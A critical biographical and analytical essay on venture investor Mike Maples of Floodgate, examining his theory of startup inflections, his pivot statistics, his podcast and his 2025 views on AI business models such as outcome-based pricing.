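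Maples thinks founders find insights by "living in the future", which means spending their time with new technologies or ways of life and noticing what is missing, rather than searching today's markets for a gap. Green fits this description only in part. He had created a car-sharing programme at his university and served on the board of the local transit district, but *It's Time for Lyft off!* (Weiss, 2013) reports that he got the idea for Zimride on a trip to Zimbabwe, where every car and van was full and people stood by the road waving money for a ride. The idea came from seeing people cope with poor infrastructure and did not involve smartphones.

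The last element is the match between a founder and the future they are trying to build, which Venture Unlocked's *Finding greatness in non-consensus startups…* calls "founder-future fit". Green had worked on shared transport for years, and Zimmer had become interested in it through a college course. Miura-Ko made much the same point, without using the term, when she said that founders with a strong vision can carry it from one product to another. Zimride's founders did this, and its original carpooling website was not what made Floodgate's money. Founder-future fit is probably the most practical part of the theory for a seed investor, who often has to decide whether to invest when the first product is wrong.

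### How much came from pivots

Maples told Clearer Thinking that Twitter and Chegg, a student services company, had gone public within a week of each other the year before Amazon bought Twitch. All three had radically changed their original ideas. When he analyzed Floodgate's investments, he found that 80% of its exit profits had come from companies that had pivoted. He gives the same figure in Masters of Scale's *Which start-ups change the future?*, but "more than 85%" in his 2024 essay. Venture Unlocked has a looser version, in which 80% of returns came from companies with "some major insight or pivot", which could include almost any successful startup.

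The figure measures profit from companies that had been sold or gone public, not how many companies pivoted. The two can differ widely when a few investments earn most of the money. Suppose a fund has ten exits, and one earns $80 million while the other nine earn $20 million combined. If only the first company pivoted, pivots produced 80% of the profit even though nine of the ten companies never changed course. Maples has not published the list behind his figure, so it could reflect only three or four companies. Lyft, which he often mentions alongside the figure, did not go public until 2019, so it cannot have been in the original count.

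The definition of a pivot also matters. Twitch changed its product after years of operation, while Okta changed its plan when it had two people and no product. Weebly apparently did not pivot. TBPN Digest's *Floodgate's Mike Maples on backing 'thunder lizard' founders* (2025) puts Floodgate's return on Weebly at about 65 times its investment, not far below its return on Twitch.

To learn whether pivoting helps, Maples would also need to know how many of his failed companies pivoted. Many may have, since a company in trouble has the most reason to try something else.

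### Does the theory explain success?

The theory as a whole has the same problem. Even if every successful company in a study had an inflection and an insight, the failures may have had them too. Capital Allocators says that Maples studied "venture winners". Fortune's 2024 article describes a wider review of hundreds of startups, including some that Floodgate turned down. The wider sample is better only if it includes failures that were judged by the same standard as the successes.

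Floodgate's own failures suggest that the standard is easy to meet. Gowalla depended on GPS in smartphones, one of the two inflections that the book credits for Lyft, and had a fairly original idea about how to use it. Maples could reply that Gowalla's insight was wrong, but he would be inferring that from the company's failure.

Some of the book's dates for Lyft are also wrong. Maples and Ziebelman connect its launch to the iPhone 4s, which they say arrived in 2012 with embedded GPS chips. Apple released that phone in 2011 and had already put GPS in the iPhone in 2008. They also write that Zimride was based on Facebook Connect and that developers got access to it in 2009, but Zimmer was already Zimride's chief operating officer in July 2008. The general point about smartphones may still hold, because a ride service needs many people to own one. But then the inflection was a gradual increase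 in ownership, and the book gives no way to tell in advance when enough people own smartphones.

Okta does not fit the theory neatly either. When Maples asked why 2009 had been the right time to start the company, McKinnon said that he had lost a promotion in a reorganisation at Salesforce and had already been thinking about the long shift to cloud computing. He described Okta's later success as gradual, because customers had to move enough of their software to the cloud before they needed Okta. By the book's definitions this sounds more like a trend than an inflection, yet Okta was one of Floodgate's best investments.

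The book discusses at length the failure of Quibi, a streaming service for short videos on phones that raised $1.75 billion and closed in October 2020, about six months after its launch. Maples and Ziebelman accept that Quibi made mistakes in execution, but argue that its deeper problem was the lack of an inflection, since mobile video was already commonplace. This is plausible, but they wrote it after the event, and they go as far as calling Quibi "predestined" to fail. They are more patient with Justin.tv, which had what they consider real inflections and still drifted for years. In 2018 Maples told Newton, in *Twitch's rise shows how social networks usually succeed on accident*, that he did not think the founders had planned their discovery of gaming. He credited them with spending so little that they were still in business when it happened. Frugality and persistence explain Twitch's success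 at least as well as broadband does.

The book's most prominent praise comes from Steve Blank, who called it "the most important start-up book of the last ten years", according to the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Blank has known Miura-Ko since her time at Stanford, so his endorsement is not independent.

Maples comes closest to answering the charge of hindsight in Fortune's 2025 report, where he warns that stories told afterwards "sanitize things a lot". He tries to go back to a company's beginnings, when its success did not look inevitable. This helps correct faulty memories, and he is candid about calling Justin.tv dumb and turning down Airbnb, but it doesn't make up for the failed companies missing from his evidence. To include them, Floodgate would have to write down which inflection each new company relies on before investing, and count how many of those companies fail anyway.

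## The podcast, his present role and his statements on AI, 2019 to 2026

Maples began presenting parts of his theory well before the book. On 19 November 2019 he released the first episode of the podcast *Starting Greatness*, a talk of under five minutes on why greatness is a decision. The podcast's feed, Floodgate's *Pattern Breakers* (2026), advertises lessons from exceptional startups "BEFORE they were successful".

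### From *Starting Greatness* to *Pattern Breakers*

Maples released most of the early episodes in same-day pairs, with a guest interview of about 40 minutes and a talk of six to eight minutes on a single lesson. He paired his interview of Andy Rachleff, a co-founder of the venture firm Benchmark, with a talk on why a startup needs a breakthrough insight. The talk paired with his interview of Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, was about living in the future. Both ideas are central to *Pattern Breakers*, which came out four and a half years later.

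Later guests included Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Tobi Lütke of Shopify and the founders of Instagram. Maples has also interviewed founders he or his firm had backed, among them Osman Rashid of Chegg, Todd McKinnon of Okta and, in February 2026, John Zimmer of Lyft. He knows those companies from the inside, but he isn't a neutral interviewer because he profited from them.

In January 2026 Maples spoke to Spenser Skates, who runs the analytics company Amplitude. Amplitude launched in 2012 in a market that looked crowded, and it struggled for more than a year. Skates had looked up earlier startups from Y Combinator, a programme for new companies, and noticed that most had failed before they learned enough to make something people wanted. He concluded that Amplitude mainly had to survive. Maples's studies of winners mostly leave out such failures, and Skates's conclusion doesn't depend on an inflection.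 It is closer to what Maples once said about the frugality of Justin.tv's founders.

Floodgate later renamed the podcast *Pattern Breakers*, presumably to match the book and probably around the time it came out in July 2024. The firm also updated the notes to old episodes, so those for interviews from 2019 now advertise the book. Episode 112, with Immad Akhund of the financial company Mercury, came out on 16 March 2026. By then Maples was releasing an episode every five to seven weeks.

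### Floodgate in 2026

Maples is still a co-founding partner at Floodgate, and Private Equity International lists him at its Menlo Park office. He has a chief of staff who graduated from Stanford in 2026, according to Floodgate's *Finn Stäblein*. He also writes for the firm's blog, where his most recent listed essays from 2025 are about how startups change what people in a market believe. In one from October, he argues that slogans such as Airbnb's "Belong anywhere" described a product and also gave customers a new way of seeing the market.

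The partnership has grown beyond its two founders. Inforcapital, an investor database, lists Iris Choi and Mike Heller as partners in an entry updated in April 2026. It also lists Valgo, an insurance company, and the software companies EFEX and Terra among Floodgate's more recent investments. It puts the firm's assets at $146 million, the size of its 2021 fund. Floodgate may not have raised another fund since then, or the database may be out of date.

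Miura-Ko made most of the recent AI investments that Floodgate publicises. Floodgate's *Ann Miura-Ko* credits her with early investments in Hebbia, Counsel Health and ReadyOn, and with backing SmarterDX, a healthcare company that sold for more than $1 billion in 2025. Maples's best-known AI investment is Applied Intuition, which makes software for carmakers. He therefore has money at stake when he talks about how AI startups can succeed.

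Floodgate doesn't give the years of Maples's eight appearances on the Midas List. Its biography of him is undated, so the decade that included them could have ended some time ago. A place on the list is also weak evidence of the quality of an investor's latest choices, because seed investments usually take years to pay off.

### What cheap cognition makes scarce

Maples gave his fullest account of AI in an interview with Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, published on 5 March 2025. In Every's *You Don’t Need More Money—Just A Better AI Strategy* (2025), Shipper presented the interview as advice on how startups could compete with much richer companies.

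Maples considers AI larger than an ordinary inflection. He calls it a "sea change", and in Every's *Transcript* he compares it with two earlier ones. The first was mass computation. When computers were expensive, their makers gave software away to keep the machines in use. The personal computer made processing power cheap, which let companies such as Microsoft and Oracle build large businesses on software licences. The second was mass connectivity, which began with the internet and continued with the iPhone. It made communication cheap and favoured companies that sold subscriptions or advertising.

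Six months later he put the argument in terms of scarcity. According to TBPN Digest, he said that cheap transistors had made software scarce, and that cheap data transmission had done the same for businesses that gather attention or benefit from network effects, where a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. He expects AI to make cognition cheap, and thinks investors should ask what will then become scarce instead of concentrating on chips, models and energy.

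The basic reasoning is sound. When one part of a product becomes cheap, people use more of it, and whoever controls another part they need can often charge more. But Maples has only two earlier cases, and he chose the scarce thing in each after seeing which companies became rich. He also says nobody yet knows what the scarce thing will be for AI. Until someone does, investors can use the argument to rule out some areas, but it is little help in choosing a company.

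Later that month his Floodgate colleague Miura-Ko published an essay called "Era of Mass Cognition", which opens with Maples's definition of an inflection.

### Competing through the business model

Talking with Shipper, Maples soon turned from technology to how companies charge. He said he knew of only nine business models in human history, though he didn't list them all, and that the newest, the subscription, was about 250 years old. He argued that a major change in technology rarely creates a new business model, but makes some old ones more attractive and others less so.

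A startup can choose a business model that its established competitors would find painful to copy. Maples calls this counter-positioning, and his main example is Google. In the 1990s Microsoft could defeat a rival by bundling a similar product with Windows, as it did to Netscape. Google gave its search engine away and sold advertising, so Microsoft could not undercut it by bundling. Maples told Shipper that no company started after 1990 on the licensing model had really mattered, because Microsoft could absorb or outcompete them all. That is too sweeping, since VMware, founded in 1998, built a very large business on software licences.

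Maples is interested in applying AI to a business model that software investors usually dislike, which he calls tailored services with long-term contracts. Law firms and defence subcontractors work this way. They need a lot of labour, and their customers often pay "cost-plus", meaning the supplier's costs plus an agreed profit. A startup could use AI to do much of the work while keeping the contract.

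His example is Text IQ, a legal AI company he was involved with. In a lawsuit between two large companies, each side may have to search an enormous number of documents for those it must give the other. Companies usually hire contractors to read them. Text IQ offered to take all the documents and pick out the relevant ones more accurately. Maples imagined a customer that had been spending $50 million a year on contractors and could now pay a tenth of that.

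At that price Text IQ would earn $5 million a year from one customer. Selling the same customer's 200 lawyers an ordinary software subscription at $20 a month each would have earned it $48,000 a year. Text IQ could charge so much more because the customer compares the price with what it pays people, not with what it pays for other software. Existing suppliers would also find it hard to respond. A contractor on cost-plus terms earns less when the work takes fewer hours, and a software company that charges per user loses revenue if its product lets the customer employ fewer people.

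Maples describes Text IQ's offer as a cheaper substitute for labour but doesn't say whether the company's fee depended on the result. Shipper distinguished between two ways of charging. A company can charge for each task, as OpenAI does when a customer pays for an answer whether or not it is any good, or only for success, for instance by taking a percentage of the extra sales that an AI sales agent brings in.

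Maples likes the second way and connected it to his time as a founder selling business software. He used to ask his colleagues what it would take to "ring the bell", after the fairground game in which a player hits a target with a mallet to send a weight upward and wins nothing unless it reaches the top. Customers didn't care whether the software worked as specified if it failed to do the job they had bought it for. He accepted that charging per task was sometimes fair, since OpenAI has still done the work of making a picture even if the user dislikes it. Shipper added that it is often hard to tell whether a job was done well, and that a failure may be the customer's fault. In document review, for example, people may not notice a missing document until much later.

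Shipper also pointed out that some established customer-service companies already charge for results. Maples argued that most others will struggle to follow because when a company has always charged per user, its product managers, finance chief and investors all think that way, and a change would upset everyone. Their reluctance gives a startup time, but perhaps not much if the established companies' customers begin to leave.

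Counter-positioning also doesn't stop another startup from matching or undercutting the new price. If Text IQ can do the work for a tenth of the old price, a competitor with the same AI models might charge a twentieth. The startup needs some other protection, which for Maples is usually specialised knowledge.

### Applied Intuition and the large AI companies

When Shipper asked how a startup could avoid being crushed by OpenAI, Maples gave the example of Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software for self-driving vehicles and technology for electric ones. He said most carmakers still relied on a century-old system of buying parts from many suppliers, and didn't really know how to build software. Applied Intuition's founders had worked in the car industry before they joined Google and Waymo, and a carmaker that needed to redesign its vehicles around software could not get that combination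 of experience from OpenAI's next product. Maples defended "AI wrappers", a dismissive name for products built on another company's model, on the same grounds, saying a wrapper could become a great company if its makers understood a process that few other people did.

Selling to manufacturers is risky, as Shipper knew from a previous company, because the customer has to need the product badly but not want to make it. In *How AI Startups Can Win With Better Strategy* (2025), Podchaser's full transcript of the conversation, Maples describes two situations in which this can last. In the first, the work is dull, which is why Uber pays Twilio to send its text messages. In the second, the customer cannot imagine how to do the work itself, and Maples gives the carmakers as an example. The second kind of dependence looks less secure, since a carmaker may learn to do the work.

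He was less consistent about the large AI companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently drawn attention by building a strong model cheaply, and Maples compared it to the early internet, which experts had dismissed as a toy. He expected more developers to work frugally and thought OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to respond because they were used to solving problems with money. Yet when Shipper said he doubted that those companies were in trouble, Maples seems to have agreed. The two views are compatible if cheap models create new businesses without destroying existing ones, but in that case DeepSeek threatened the large companies less than his comparison suggested.

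### Using AI to judge startups

Maples told Shipper that he used AI tools for three to five hours a day. He had built a database of startups whose seed investors could have made 100 times their money, and had asked AI models to look for what the startups had in common. The database included the original pitches of Airbnb, Dropbox and Pinterest. He was also preparing tools called "atomic eggs", after the egg in his Godzilla analogy. A user would upload a startup's pitch, and the tool would pick out its insight and the inflections it relied on.

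Shipper asked whether such a tool, using only the theories available at the time, could have recognised Google or Airbnb. Maples, who had turned down Airbnb, doubted that it could have predicted the company's success. He said he had an easier test in mind, which was whether a pitch deserved more of his time and whether it contained something "wacky and good" that he might miss when busy and tired.

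Testing the tool on past winners has the same weakness as the book, though, because it leaves out the failures. AI models are also trained on years of articles about Airbnb, so a model's praise for the company's first pitch may reflect what happened later. Testing the tool on new pitches would be fairer.

### Founders, funding and risk

According to TBPN Digest, Maples now sorts founders into four groups named after the years of American college, and invests almost entirely in the first and last. "Freshmen", such as the founders of Justin.tv and Weebly, know too little about Silicon Valley to do anything but build and sell. "Seniors", such as Qasar Younis of Applied Intuition, have learned from experience that little else matters. He avoids "sophomores", who have read too much advice, and "juniors", who often come from Google or Facebook, raise $5 million seed rounds and pay their friends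 too well. But Younis had also worked at Google, so an investor cannot tell a junior from a senior by their CV, and may be tempted to classify founders after seeing how their companies turn out.

AI has increased his interest in the freshmen. He described visiting companies where people two years out of college sent AI agents to collect information for them and were puzzled that anyone would work differently. He said that they, like Mark Zuckerberg when he started Facebook, had nothing to unlearn.

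Shipper, whose company had ten people and three software products, wondered whether such businesses needed venture capital. Maples was sympathetic, and said the cost of building a product had fallen sharply again, as it had when he became an investor. He tells founders that his funds are small, that he is under no pressure to invest a lot, and that he would prefer a company to raise a single round if it needs no more. He later interviewed Wade Foster of Zapier, which had raised $1.3 million and was worth an estimated $5 billion.

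A company like that can be ideal for a seed investor, because no later rounds dilute the stake. But founders with healthy profits and no other investors may never want to sell, and Floodgate has to return cash to the people who invest in its funds.

In September 2025 Maples told TBPN that software startups could find investors at every cheque size, but companies that combined software with physical products could not. He has personally invested in one such company, Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger aircraft. He suggested a new kind of finance that would release money as a company removed each technical risk, so that founders wouldn't have to rescue their companies themselves, as Elon Musk had done with Tesla and SpaceX.

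Maples discussed risk with Shipper mainly as an advantage for small companies. Nobody had heard of Justin.tv, so it could launch a product with security flaws that would have embarrassed Google. He said that not being "burdened by what could go wrong" helped startups try things that might go right. He also predicted software that would adapt to its surroundings without waiting for its programmers, and was enthusiastic about what this would mean for product design. He did not discuss AI alignment, loss of control or regulation in the interview. He mentioned replacing paid work only as a business opportunity, and did not say what would happen to the people who had been reading the documents.
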